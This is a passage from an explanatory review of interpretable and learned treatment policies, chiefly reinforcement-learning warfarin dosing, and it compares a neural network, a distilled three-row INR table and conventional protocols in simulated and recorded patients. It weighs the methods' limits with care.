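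The loss from the monotone requirement is small partly because everyone in the model starts healthy, and the loss is greatest in patients who have already had a heart attack or stroke. When Garcia and colleagues instead spread the starting patients evenly over all conditions and years, the loss rose from 18.33 to 129.13 QALYs per 100,000 people. (Both figures leave out 13 million people for whom some of the calculations took too long.) Even the larger loss is only about 11 hours per person.

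Ranking the drugs badly also raised the price. The model's risk formula uses systolic pressure, the upper of the two blood pressure readings. When the team instead ranked drugs by their effect on the lower reading, the monotone price rose to 71.49, while the class-ordered price rose only to 19.60. Grouping treatments therefore gives some protection against a wrong ranking.

However, these policies aren't short. The computer solved a separate problem for each survey record, with a one-hour limit, and the monotone requirement applies only to the conditions that one patient might pass through. Two patients with different ages and cholesterol levels get separate plans, and no single table covers both. The 15.55 is therefore the loss from giving each patient a plan that makes sense to a doctor. A one-page monotone protocol for everyone would lose at least as much, and possibly far more, because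 it would have to be short and meet the same requirement.

*Model-Based Q-Learning with Monotone Policies for Personalized Management of Hypertension* (Marrero and Yi, 2024) drops the assumption that the designer knows exactly how patients' health will change. Its algorithm learned monotone policies from 100,000 simulated histories for each patient profile. The learned policies came within 0.007 QALYs of the optimum, or about two and a half days per person. Part of that gap comes from imperfect learning. For a patient with high blood pressure who was still healthy, the learned policy gave two half-dose drugs, while the best monotone policy gave three.

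### Rules without memory

A memoryless policy uses only the latest observation, as the warfarin threshold rule does when it picks a row. According to *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015), there is always an optimal memoryless policy if the latest observation reveals the full state of the system. For example, someone playing noughts and crosses can see the board and doesn't need to know the order of the moves.

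An INR gives much less information. Two patients can both have an INR of 1.7 even though one is far more sensitive to warfarin, or started a higher dose three days ago that hasn't taken full effect. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the decision-maker sees only clues to a hidden state.

In some problems, even the best memoryless policy, which ignores earlier clues, is arbitrarily worse than a policy with memory. Researchers had largely dismissed memoryless policies for this reason, according to Cohen and Parmentier (2022) in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*. But when Cohen and Parmentier computed the best memoryless policy for each problem in a large public test collection, it came within 20% of the optimum in 60% of them. The worst case is therefore a poor guide to the typical one, although these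 weren't dosing problems and a 20% loss would be serious in medicine.

A policy can also benefit from history without storing all of it. Cohen and Parmentier use the standard result that the probabilities of the hidden states, given everything observed so far, contain all the information a policy needs. If the only hidden fact about a warfarin patient were whether they are sensitive to the drug, their whole history would reduce to one number, such as a 70% chance of being sensitive. A dosing table with an extra column for that number would still be readable, though someone would have to calculate the number.

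Memoryless rules also depend on the mix of patients, and here the rule itself changes the mix. van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, write the value of action $a$ after observation $o$ as

$$\bar{Q}(o,a) = \sum_s Q(s,a)\,\Pr(s \mid o)$$

This is the average value of the action over the hidden states $s$ that could have produced the observation. If the observation reveals the state, one probability is 1 and the rest are 0, so the average is just the action's value in that state. Otherwise, the probabilities depend on earlier treatment. For example, if a clinic starts making larger dose increases at low INRs, more of its sensitive patients will overshoot, and fewer of them will have low INRs at the next visit. The best dose change for a low INR may then be different.

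For this reason, van Zuijlen and Antunes change the policy at one time step, recalculate the mix, and then move to the next step. No change makes the policy worse, but the process can stop at a policy that only several simultaneous changes would improve. Correcting every row of a warfarin table at once, using data collected under the old table, could make the table worse, because each correction assumes a mix of patients that the other corrections may change.

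### What a patient's history is worth

A hypothetical clinic sees many patients with the same low INR. Of these, 80% are ordinary and 20% are sensitive, meaning that a change of dose affects them more. The clinician can raise the dose by 20% or by 5%, with these chances of bringing the INR into range:

| | Ordinary patients | Sensitive patients |
|---|---|---|
| Increase by 20% | 90% | 30% |
| Increase by 5% | 60% | 80% |

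If she knows only the INR, she has to treat everyone alike. The larger increase succeeds in $0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 78\%$ of cases and the smaller one in 64%, so she chooses the larger. If she knew each patient's type, she would succeed in $0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 80\% = 88\%$ of cases, 10 percentage points more.

A patient's history is less reliable than that. Suppose it records his response to an earlier dose increase, which identifies his type correctly 80% of the time, whichever type he is. Out of 100 patients, the history labels 16 of the 20 sensitive patients as sensitive, but also 16 of the 80 ordinary ones, so a patient with that label is equally likely to be either type. For these patients the smaller increase succeeds 70% of the time and the larger one 60%, so the doctor switches to the smaller. Her overall success rate rises to 81.2%.

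If the history is right only 70% of the time, it labels 14 sensitive and 24 ordinary patients as sensitive. A patient with that label has only a 37% chance of being sensitive, and the smaller increase is better only when that chance is above 37.5%. She should therefore give everyone the larger increase, as she would without the history, and her success rate stays at 78%. If she followed the label, her success rate would fall to 77.8%.

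De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove the general result. If $v(p)$ is the success rate of the best choice when the chance of being sensitive is $p$, then here

$$v(p) = \max(0.9 - 0.6p,\; 0.6 + 0.2p)$$

and the value of information is the average of $v$ after receiving it, minus $v$ before. For someone who chooses ideally, this is never negative. It is positive only if the information can make the original best choice no longer the best. The 70% history moves $p$ from 20% to either 10% or 37%, and the larger increase is best at both.

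The same history would be valuable in a clinic where 37.5% of patients were sensitive. Without any history, the two increases would do equally well there, and a history that is right 70% of the time would raise the success rate from 67.5% to 75%. De Lara and Gossner show that information matters most in such ties, where even a weak clue can decide the choice. A weak clue would also usually help a little if the clinician could choose any increase, rather than one of two, and the best increase shifted smoothly with $p$.

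Two clues can be useful together even when neither is useful alone, so a researcher who tests them separately may wrongly discard both. Suppose the clinic has a second clue that is right 70% of the time, with errors unrelated to those of the first. When both clues indicate that a patient is sensitive, the chance that he is sensitive is 58%, and the smaller increase becomes the better choice. Using both clues raises the success rate to 80.7%.

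The averages hide what happens to sensitive patients:

| History | Ordinary patients in range | Sensitive patients in range | All patients in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| Right 70% of the time | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| Right 80% of the time | 84% | 70% | 81.2% |
| Always right | 90% | 80% | 88% |

Without history, the clinic's average success rate is 10 percentage points lower than if it knew every patient's type. The rate is 50 points lower for sensitive patients and unchanged for ordinary patients. The history that is right 80% of the time raises the average by only 3.2 points, but it more than doubles the success rate for sensitive patients and lowers it by 6 points for ordinary patients.

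Whether the 70% history is worthless also depends on how much the clinic values success in each type of patient. A failed 20% increase in a sensitive patient probably raises the INR above the range and creates a risk of bleeding, while a failed 5% increase in an ordinary patient probably leaves the INR a little low. If the clinic valued success in a sensitive patient just 3% more than in an ordinary one, it should follow the 70% history.

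The clinician's best rule with history is to raise the dose by 5% if the patient responded strongly last time and by 20% otherwise. This rule is also easy to read, so the loss in this example comes entirely from missing information.

### How extra inputs can make a learned policy worse

An ideal policy can't do worse with an extra input, because it can always ignore it, but for a learned policy the inputs to ignore have to be identified from limited data.

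Suppose the same clinic doesn't know the success rates and has to estimate them from 240 past patients with that INR, 120 on each increase. The larger increase succeeds in 78% of patients and the smaller in 64%, so the clinic will pick the wrong one less than 1% of the time. Now suppose it also uses the patient's month of birth, which has no effect on warfarin. It then has only ten patients on each increase for each birth month. If it picks whichever increase did better among patients born in the same month, and tosses a coin for ties, it will be wrong for about one month in four. Its success rate falls by about 3.5 points, slightly more than the 80% history added.

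This is overfitting, in which a policy learns chance patterns in its data that won't recur in new patients. François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017), in *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*, divide a learned policy's loss into two parts. Bias is the loss that would remain with unlimited data because the policy ignores useful history. Overfitting is the additional loss from having limited data. They prove an upper limit for each:

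$$\text{bias} \le \frac{2\epsilon R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

$$\text{overfitting} \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|\Phi||A|^{1+|\Phi|}}{\delta}}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward at one step, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, as in the formula for $Q$. In the first limit, $\epsilon$ measures how much the policy's shortened history distorts the probabilities of the hidden states, so it is zero if the shortened history leaves out nothing that matters. In the second, $|\Phi|$ is the number of different histories the policy distinguishes, $|A|$ is the number of treatments, and $n$ is the number of past cases for each combination of history and treatment. The second limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

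A warfarin table that divides the current INR into six ranges distinguishes six histories. Adding the previous INR makes 36, and adding the one before that makes 216. With seven possible dose changes, the number of possible tables grows from 117,649 for one INR to a 31-digit number for two. Each extra INR also spreads the same data over six times as many histories. Together, these effects raise the upper limit on overfitting about sixfold for each INR added.

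Both limits are loose, and François-Lavet and colleagues consider testing candidate policies on data held back from training more useful in practice. The second limit also assumes that the data include every treatment after every history. Patient records don't meet this assumption, since clinicians hardly ever raise the dose at an INR of 5.

The team then tested policies with histories of one, two and three observations on 50 randomly generated problems. The shortest history did best when there were few recorded runs to learn from, but longer histories overtook it as the number of runs grew towards 5,000. Neural networks overfitted less than a method that counted past outcomes, but they overfitted more with a long history than with a short one. Overfitting may be one reason why the warfarin network from Petch and colleagues did no better with more inputs, though the extra inputs may just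 have added little.

Overfitting can also exaggerate how much worse an interpretable rule performs than a complex model. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025), a marketing study, compared a neural network with a three-clause rule for deciding whom to include in a mailing. On new data, the rule earned an expected \$2.80 per person, 23 cents less than the network. The gap had been larger on the data used for fitting, probably because the network had overfitted. The rule also slightly outperformed two other statistical methods, which earned \$2.78 and \$2.70. The study attributes the rule's success to customers differing little in how they responded to the mailing, which made the best policy fairly simple. A short dosing rule would likewise lose little if patients with the same INR responded similarly to dose changes.

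### Charging a policy for the information it collects

Even useful information may not be worth collecting if it takes an expensive or unpleasant test. Lakkaraju and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Cost-Effective Treatment Regimes Using Markov Decision Processes*, include this cost when a computer searches for a policy. Their policies are lists of if-then rules, and the computer looks for the list that maximises

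$$w_1 \times \text{average outcome} \;-\; w_2 \times \text{average assessment cost} \;-\; w_3 \times \text{average treatment cost}$$

The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set how much each part counts. The assessment cost covers every characteristic that the doctor has to check before reaching the rule that applies. A patient who matches the first rule therefore costs less to assess than one who matches the fifth, and rule lists that check low-cost characteristics first tend to score better.

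Lakkaraju and Rudin tested this on the records of about 60,000 asthma patients, whose doctors had given them either quick-relief drugs or long-term controller drugs. Each simple fact, such as age or a cough, had a cost of 1 point. Three breathing tests had higher costs: 2 for peak flow, 4 for spirometry and 6 for methacholine, which checks how easily the airways narrow. Outcome scores ranged from 0 for an attack within two weeks to 100 for at least four months without one.

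| Policy | Average outcome | Average assessment cost | Characteristics checked per patient | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With all costs | 74.38 | 13.87 | 7.23 | 6 |
| Without the assessment cost | 78.32 | 18.28 | 8.97 | 9 |
| Outcome-weighted learning, which uses every characteristic | 71.02 | 25 | 16 | n/a |
| The patients' doctors | 68.32 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

Penalizing the use of information lowered the average outcome by about 4 points and the assessment cost by about 4.4. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the assessment costs, which Lakkaraju and Rudin based on inconvenience to patients. The penalty also shortened the list from nine rules to six. The methacholine test appears only in the last rule before the default, so only 8.23% of patients need it.

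The comparison with the doctors is weaker evidence. When a policy chose a drug that the patient hadn't received, Lakkaraju and Rudin had to predict the outcome with a regression model. The doctors may also have known things about their patients that weren't in the records.

For warfarin, earlier INRs and doses cost almost nothing if they are already in the patient's chart, whereas a genetic test costs money. Suppose the hypothetical clinic could buy a test that always identified sensitive patients. Testing everyone would raise its success rate from 78% to 88%. Using only the history, which is right 80% of the time, the clinic would label 32% of patients as sensitive. Testing just those patients would raise the success rate to 86%, which is four-fifths of the improvement with about a third of the tests.

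## Simulated patients: from a neural network to a three-row warfarin table

The hypothetical clinic had only two types of patient and two possible dose increases, so we can calculate its losses by hand. A computer can do the same for thousands of varied patients over months of treatment. Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues at the University of Iowa did this for warfarin. They measured TTR at several stages between their neural network and its three-row table, so we can work out where the table loses performance.

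### How to simulate a patient on warfarin

Reinforcement learning improves by trying doses, some of them bad, and seeing what happens. It needs simulated patients because doctors can't give bad doses to real ones, and because no trial could enrol as many patients as the training requires.

A simulator of this kind has two parts. The pharmacokinetic part calculates how much of the drug is in the body, and the pharmacodynamic part calculates what that amount does to clotting. Augustin and colleagues, who built a warfarin simulator at Oxford, write the first part as

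$$\frac{da_d}{dt} = -k_a a_d + r(t), \qquad \frac{da_c}{dt} = k_a a_d - k_e a_c$$

Here $r(t)$ is the rate of dosing, $a_d$ is the amount of warfarin waiting to be absorbed, and $a_c$ is the amount in circulation. The constants $k_a$ and $k_e$ set how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. On a steady dose, $a_c$ settles at $r/k_e$. A patient who eliminates warfarin half as fast therefore ends up with twice as much in circulation on the same dose, and takes about twice as long to reach that level. In the Oxford simulator, the CYP2C9 gene affects $k_e$, while VKORC1 affects how much of the drug is needed to slow clotting.

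The Iowa simulator calculates each patient's INR from age, the two genes and the doses so far, and adds random noise to the drug level and the INR measurement. Its virtual patients have an average age of 67, and 95% are white. About 12% take amiodarone, but the simulator doesn't use this to calculate the INR. It also leaves out antibiotics, changes of diet and missed tablets. Apart from the noise, a virtual patient responds to warfarin in the same way throughout.

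The virtual patients have neither brief disturbances nor lasting changes, which limits what the simulations can show about patient history. A clinician may need months of a real patient's records to tell the two apart.

### What the network learned to aim for

Each week, the reward in the 2024 work is

$$-4\sum_{t=1}^{7} \eta^{t}\,(2.5 - \text{INR}_t)^2$$

where $\text{INR}_t$ is the INR on day $t$ after the visit. The simulator can supply a value for every day, so the reward doesn't need Rosendaal's straight lines. The policy itself sees only the INR on the day of the visit.

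The factor $\eta$ is slightly greater than 1 and gives later days more weight. Suppose one patient's INR is 2.6, 2.7, 2.8 and 2.9 on four successive days, and another's takes the same values in reverse. Without $\eta$, both get a penalty of 1.2. If $\eta$ is 1.1, the rising INR gets 1.65 and the falling one 1.41, so training favours doses that bring the INR back towards 2.5.

Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues also set $\gamma$, the discount on later rewards, to 0.5. Each week counts half as much as the week before, so the first two weeks after a decision carry about three-quarters of the total weight. That is too short a horizon for a drug that acts as slowly as warfarin. It rewards giving more than the patient will eventually need, so that the INR rises quickly, and then cutting back. This may be one reason the learned policy makes such large dose changes.

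### How much history the network needs

Anzabi Zadeh, Street and Thomas (2023), in *Optimizing warfarin dosing using deep reinforcement learning*, first trained a network to handle the whole treatment. It chose a daily dose between 0 and 15 mg, in steps of 0.5 mg, on days 2 and 5 and then every seven days. In the simulator it was trained on, the network beat a set of accepted clinical protocols "by a wide margin". A review, *Beyond Prediction* (2025), lists what appear to be this network's results for time in therapeutic range (TTR): 92.4% for patients of normal sensitivity to warfarin, 89.3% for sensitive patients and 90.5% for highly sensitive ones.

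In that work, giving the network a longer history of INRs and doses had improved dosing only marginally, and leaving out genotype had worsened it only slightly. The team therefore limited the 2024 network's inputs to the last two INRs, the last dose and the duration of that dose.

In a simulated 90-day trial, a published formula from the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium (IWPC) set the dose for the first four days, and the 2024 network adjusted it once a week from day 5. The team compared the network with two protocols from American healthcare systems, Aurora and Intermountain. Both protocols also started with the IWPC formula, then used an adjustment formula that includes genotype and earlier INRs, and finally a maintenance table based on the current INR.

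The first test used 2,000 virtual patients:

| Dosing method | Normal sensitivity | Sensitive | Highly sensitive | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with recent INRs and last dose | 83.8% | 85.7% | 83.8% | 84.5% |
| The same, with age and genotype added | 82.9% | 84.0% | 80.9% | 83.2% |
| Aurora | 76.4% | 60.1% | 25.9% | 68.6% |
| Intermountain | 64.7% | 46.4% | 11.1% | 56.1% |

Age and genotype didn't help, even though the simulator uses both to calculate the INR. This is probably because the network can infer their effect from the patient's response. A patient with an INR of 2.5 on 2 mg a day is sensitive to warfarin, whichever genes are responsible. Genotype should be most useful before the first INR test, but the network takes over only after four days of treatment.

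Extra inputs can't make an ideal policy worse, so the 1.3-point drop is a sign of imperfect training. Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues don't consider it significant.

The conventional protocols did worst with highly sensitive patients, probably in part because they change the dose slowly. Aurora changes it by at most 10%, except in extreme cases. If a patient starts on twice the right dose, cuts of 10% a week take seven weeks to halve it, which is more than half the trial. But Intermountain allows changes of up to 15% and still did worse than Aurora, so the size of the dose changes can't be the whole explanation.

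The trial also suits a policy that makes large dose changes. It covers the first three months of treatment, when many patients are still far from the right dose, whereas clinics use maintenance tables for years on patients who are mostly stable. And virtual patients come in every week and take every tablet. In real patients' records, a threshold rule came much closer to a learned policy.

### Action forging

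The 2024 network could choose among 21 percentage changes in dose, too many for a short table. Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues therefore retrained it with two methods they call action forging, because the methods reshape the network's choices.

These methods depend on how the network learns. The team used proximal policy optimization, which trains two networks together. One gives each possible dose change a probability, and the other estimates how well patients in the same state usually do. When a change turns out better than the estimate, training makes it more probable. After training, the computer always picks the most probable change. The team preferred this method to Q-learning, which they had used in earlier work, because it let them directly adjust the scores behind the probabilities.

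The first method is a penalty that removes dose options. In the last layer of the network, each option $j$ has its own list of weights $W_j$. Training adds a penalty proportional to

$$L = \sum_j \lVert W_j \rVert_2$$

where $\lVert W_j \rVert_2$ is the length of the list, in the sense of Pythagoras' theorem. A penalty on length tends to shrink some lists all the way to zero, at which point the option drops out. The designers don't have to decide in advance whether a table should offer 10%, 15% or 50%.

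The other method is a bonus for leaving the dose alone. It adds 0.2 to the score for no change and lowers the scores of the other options, by 0.09 for a 10% change and by less for larger changes, down to zero for a 100% change. A patient whose dose is nearly right therefore tends to stay on it, while one who needs a large change can still get it. The team phased the bonus in because using it from the start would have kept the network from trying enough doses to learn from.

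| Training | Different changes used | Visits with no change | TTR, all patients | TTR, highly sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forging | 7 | 0% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Penalty of 0.001 | 5 | n/a | 86.7% | 85.1% |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 4 | 0% | 84.8% | 81.5% |
| Penalty of 0.1, with bonus | 3 | 62.2% | 85.1% | 82.0% |
| Penalty of 1, with bonus | 3 | 71.9% | 84.3% | 75.7% |

(The paper gives the unforged network's TTR in highly sensitive patients as 83.3% in some places and 83.8% in others.)

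The original network changed the dose at every visit. Few patients or clinicians would accept that, and Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues note that frequent changes make patients less likely to take their tablets correctly. TTR does not reflect this problem. With the bonus and a penalty of 0.1, the network left the dose unchanged at 62% of visits and kept patients in range just as well. It used only three options: cut the dose by 50%, leave it unchanged, or raise it by 60%.

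Pushing too hard for simplicity reduced performance. When the team raised the penalty to 1 without the bonus, TTR fell to 78.0%, and to 63.7% in highly sensitive patients.

Performance rose from 84.5% to 86.7% with the smallest penalty in the table. A penalty can't improve an ideal policy, so the original network had not found the best policy available to it. Differences of one or two percentage points between these networks are therefore too small to interpret.

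### Distilling the network into a table

The team next recorded what the forged network did for its 2,000 test patients and fitted a decision tree to those choices. They gave the tree only the current INR, because conventional maintenance tables use nothing else. After they merged similar branches by hand, the whole protocol was this:

| INR | Change to the dose |
|---|---|
| 2.27 or less | Increase by 60% |
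| Above 2.27, up to 2.94 | No change |
| Above 2.94 | Decrease by 50% |

Aurora has eight distinct decisions and Intermountain has 11. The team tested the three-row table on 2,000 new virtual patients, and it beat both:

| Dosing method | Normal sensitivity | Sensitive | Highly sensitive | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged network (first test group) | 84.4% | 86.4% | 82.0% | 85.1% |
| Three-row table | 84.0% | 71.1% | 49.3% | 78.0% |
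| Aurora | 76.4% | 60.1% | 27.0% | 68.8% |
| Intermountain | 65.2% | 46.8% | 11.5% | 56.6% |

The table did as well as the network for patients of normal sensitivity, so its overall shortfall came entirely from the other patients. Highly sensitive patients spent about 33 percentage points less time in range with the table than with the forged network, or roughly a month of the 90 days. This barely affects the overall average because such patients are rare. The group and overall figures are consistent only if fewer than about one patient in 20 was highly sensitive.

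The forged network differs from the table mainly in using the previous INR, the last dose and its duration. Both choose among the same three dose changes, so having few options can't explain the gap between them. Having few rows can't explain it either. If a higher INR never leads to a higher dose, a rule that chooses among three changes from the INR alone needs only two cut-offs, so more rows would add nothing.

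Older history added little once the network was given the last step of treatment. The team never tested a network without that step, but the table, which doesn't use it, does much worse. This work is therefore not evidence that a patient's history hardly matters.

Some of the loss may also come from how the team made the table. They fitted the tree to match the network's choice at as many visits as possible, counting every visit equally, so matching it for a rare type of patient barely improves the fit. The training data also came from patients whom the network was dosing, most of whom were in range. Once the table sets the doses, its mistakes produce more patients with unusual INRs. A search for the two cut-offs and two dose changes that give the highest TTR might find a better three-row table.

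For these reasons, the 6.5-point difference between the original network and the table does not measure how much performance is lost by requiring an interpretable policy. Measuring that would require comparing the best interpretable policy with the best uninterpretable one.

### Why the last dose matters

A calculation shows how a rule that ignores the last dose can go wrong. Suppose two patients are each on twice the right dose and have an INR of 5.0. One eliminates half of the warfarin in his blood every two days, the other every six days. For simplicity, assume that the INR is proportional to the amount of warfarin in the blood, with no further delay. Both patients follow the three-row table and have a test every week.

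| Week | INR, fast elimination | New dose, as a share of the right dose | INR, slow elimination | New dose, as a share of the right dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 100% | 5.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 100% | 3.6 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 100% | 2.3 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 100% | 1.7 | 80% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 100% | 1.9 | 128% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 100% | 2.6 | 128% |

The table puts both patients on the right dose at once. A week later, the slow patient still has a lot of the old warfarin in his blood, so his INR is 3.6 and the table halves his dose again. By week 3 his INR is too low. The table then raises the dose twice and overshoots, and in week 7 his INR goes back above 3.

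A clinician with his chart would see in week 1 that his dose had been halved and that his INR had fallen from 5.0 to 3.6, so she would probably wait. If she did, his INR would be about 3.0 in week 2 and 2.7 in week 3.

This is only a sketch, but slow elimination is one cause of warfarin sensitivity, so it may explain much of the table's poor result in sensitive patients. A possible remedy is a nine-cell table, with three rows for the current INR and three columns for the last dose change (raised, unchanged or cut), which would still fit on a card. Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues didn't test one, so their results don't show how much of the network's advantage a slightly longer readable rule could keep.

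### The table applied to a patient already in range

For example, if a man takes 5 mg of warfarin a day and has an INR of 2.2, he is in range. A conventional rule leaves his dose unchanged, but the three-row table raises it by 60%, to 8 mg.

If he eliminates warfarin at the faster rate in the example above, his INR a week later is about 3.4. The table halves his dose to 4 mg, and the following week his INR is 1.9. The table then raises the dose to 6.4 mg, where it stays, and his INR settles at 2.7. He has had three large dose changes in three weeks and has been out of range for about seven days. Under the conventional rule, he would have stayed at 5 mg and in range throughout.

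Conventional rules also change the dose far less when the INR is out of range. The *Coumadin Clinic Protocol 2007* (2007), a clinic's guide to warfarin (brand name Coumadin), raises the weekly dose by 5% to 20% for an INR below 2 and lowers it by 5% to 15% for an INR of 3 to 3.5. *Evidence-Based Adjustment of Warfarin (Coumadin) Doses*, a guide for family doctors, gives the example of a woman on 40 mg a week whose INR has risen from 2.9 to 3.6. It recommends a cut of 5% to 10%, so her doctor lowers the dose to 37.5 mg and tests again in one to two weeks, whereas the three-row table would cut the dose to 20 mg.

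Large dose changes help patients who start far from the right dose, as many of the virtual patients did, but they make less sense for patients who have been stable on nearly the same dose for years.

### What a clinician could question

A clinician can find several problems with the three-row table in a few minutes, without any data. The most obvious, as noted above, is that it makes large changes to doses that are working. Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues see the cut-offs inside the target range as a way to act before the INR leaves it. They suggest that the squared penalty may have made the policy cautious, and that a different group of patients might give different cut-offs.

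The last row of the table covers every INR above 2.94, so a patient at 3.0 and a patient at 9 both get half their usual dose. Under conventional protocols, the patient at 9 would skip doses because the risk of bleeding is immediate.

The table also has no column for when to test again. The simulated patients had a test every seven days, which limited the harm from a wrong change. Many stable patients go four weeks between tests, and a month on a dose 60% too high is much more dangerous than a week. So a clinic that adopted the table would also have to test patients weekly.

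Measurement error can also change the dose. Augustin and colleagues assume that an INR test is typically off by about 10%. If so, a patient whose true INR is a steady 2.6 would get a reading outside the table's middle row about one time in five, and each such reading would change his dose by at least half. With cut-offs at 2 and 3, about one reading in 12 would trigger a change, usually of only 10%.

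She could also raise some of these objections to the forged network, because its three dose changes are known, but she couldn't see when it makes each one. It might raise the dose at an INR of 2.2 only if the INR was falling, which would be more sensible than the table's rule.

However, she couldn't tell from reading the table that highly sensitive patients would spend half their time out of range on it. That took a simulation with separate results for each group. If she corrected the table, for instance by adding a row for INRs above 5, someone would have to rerun the simulation, because the 78.0% result applies only to the current table.

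### Testing a policy on someone else's patients

The network and the table both did well on patients from the simulator used to train the network. This test favors both of them, even with new patients, because the policy learned from the same equations that determine how those patients respond to warfarin, an advantage that Aurora and Intermountain did not have.

Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues checked for this in 2023 by testing their earlier network on a different model of warfarin. There, the network lost its wide margin over the clinical protocols and performed only comparably to them. This result is somewhat reassuring because the network was no worse than the protocols, but much of its apparent superiority depended on the simulator.

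They didn't report the same check for the 2024 network or the three-row table. Until someone does, 84.5% and 78.0% are better for comparing the two with each other than for predicting how either would do against Aurora in a clinic. Even that comparison could change if a real patient's sensitivity shifts with illness and other drugs. The last dose and INR may then be a worse guide than they were in the simulator, or older history may become more useful.

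Shared software could make such checks routine. Dhia's *hemosim* (2026), an open-source package, includes a 90-day warfarin trial and uses separate virtual patients for training and testing. Dhia states that the package doesn't include a trained policy ready for bedside use.

### The Oxford simulated trials

Augustin and colleagues included a change of simulator in their study design. They used a detailed model to generate patients, tracking 53 blood components, including the clotting factors. Patients' dietary vitamin K varied from day to day, and doses and tests were on average half an hour late. The team first used this model to simulate the trials that normally precede a drug's approval, and fitted three dosing methods to the results. They then tried each method on the same 1,000 virtual patients for 19 days, with daily INR tests.

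The regression method was a neural network that predicted one fixed daily dose from age and genotype. Deep reinforcement learning chose each day's dose from age, genotype and the current INR. It was trained on a simpler warfarin model, so the trial tested it on equations that were not used in its training. The third method used the simpler model directly. It re-estimated each patient's response from all of their INRs and doses so far, then calculated the doses that should bring their INR to 2.5.

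| Method | Patient information used | In range on the last day | Median TTR | Highest INR in any patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Age and genotype | 47.0% | 45% | 7.99 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | The same, plus current INR | 65.8% | 68% | 29.03 |
| Pharmacological equations | The same, plus all earlier INRs and doses | 75.1% | 74% | 4.91 |

Each method used more information than the one above it and kept patients in range for longer. The methods also differ in form, so the extra information may not explain all of the improvement. Regression was also at a disadvantage because it gave the maintenance dose from the first day, and the INR took a long time to rise. One patient whose predicted dose was right didn't reach the target range until day 8.

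Still, the results fit the Iowa finding that a patient's response provides information that age and genes don't. The Oxford team followed two patients of the same age with the same genotype. Regression gave both 4.5 mg a day, which was right for one and too much for the other. The pharmacological equations also gave both the same starting dose, but lowered it faster for the more sensitive patient once his INRs came in.

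The equations tended to underestimate how strongly patients would respond, and 96% of patients dosed with them had an INR above 3 at some point, compared with 65% of those dosed by deep reinforcement learning. But the overshoot was small, and no patient's INR reached 5 with the equations.

The INR of 29 under deep reinforcement learning came from a mistake in the policy. The INR was the policy's only changing input, so Augustin and colleagues could plot the dose against it for any combination of age and genes. Below an INR of about 4, the policy sensibly gave high doses at low INRs and low doses at higher ones. But it raised the dose to 5 mg a day at an INR of 4.3 for one combination and at 5.05 for another, when patients with an INR that high need less warfarin or none.

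Such high INRs were rare in training, so the policy had little chance to learn how to respond to them. In the few patients who reached them, each extra dose raised the INR further. This problem was not visible in the median TTR of 68% because most patients never reached such INRs. Only 32 of the 1,000 ended the trial with an INR above 4, compared with 149 under regression.

The Iowa table can't make this mistake, because it halves the dose at every INR above 2.94.

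The deep reinforcement learning policy also had a problem in common with the unforged Iowa network. For one patient, it kept switching between 12 mg and 3 mg a day. It didn't account for the last dose, and it treated each INR as if it depended only on the previous day's INR and dose, although warfarin's effect can take up to 10 days to develop. Augustin and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which a similar policy did better when it used more than one recent INR.

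Researchers at the University of Louisville planned to take a learned policy from simulation to patients. They registered a randomised trial, *Reinforcement Learning for Warfarin Dosing*, in which a reinforcement learning tool would set doses for 80 people and experts for another 80, for six months. The main outcome was to be the share of time in range. The registry lists the trial as withdrawn, with no participants.

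## Warfarin records: a learned policy against a threshold rule

Without a trial, the best evidence on how a learned policy would dose real patients comes from the records of past patients. Petch and colleagues had unusually good records, from the warfarin groups of four large trials that compared newer anticoagulants with warfarin. They trained their policy on 22,502 patients from three trials (ARISTOTLE, ENGAGE AF-TIMI 48 and ROCKET AF) and tested it on 5,730 patients from the fourth, RE-LY. Their main aim was to see whether the policy could match the threshold rule rather than beat it.

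### Learning from visits at irregular intervals

Real patients don't come in at regular intervals, whereas a simulator can test every virtual patient on the same day each week. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022) developed the learning method in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, using data from the same four trials. In that data, visits were 23 days apart on average, with gaps ranging from one day to three months.

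Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes equal time steps, so Fatemi and colleagues tried cutting each record into days and filling in the missing INRs with straight lines between tests. The resulting policy mostly recommended no dose change. If a clinician changes the dose and next sees the patient 23 days later, she has made one decision, but the daily record contains one change and 22 days of "no change". The straight lines also leak information from the future, because the estimated INR on day 10 depends on the test on day 23.

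The semi-Markov method behind the earlier formula for $Q$ keeps one decision per visit. If a clinician raises the dose by more than 20% on day 5 and the patient returns on day 10, that counts as one choice that lasted five days. The straight lines help score the choice but are not an input to the policy.

Few studies handle timing this carefully. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies that had learned treatment policies from health records. Only the one by Petch and colleagues explicitly modelled irregular decisions, while 43 used data converted to equal intervals. Frost and colleagues then trained insulin policies for simulated diabetes patients. Policies trained on data in four-hour blocks did up to 60% worse than those trained on the original timings. When the data were in blocks, a standard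 evaluation also predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Insulin works much faster than warfarin, so the size of the loss may not be the same for warfarin.

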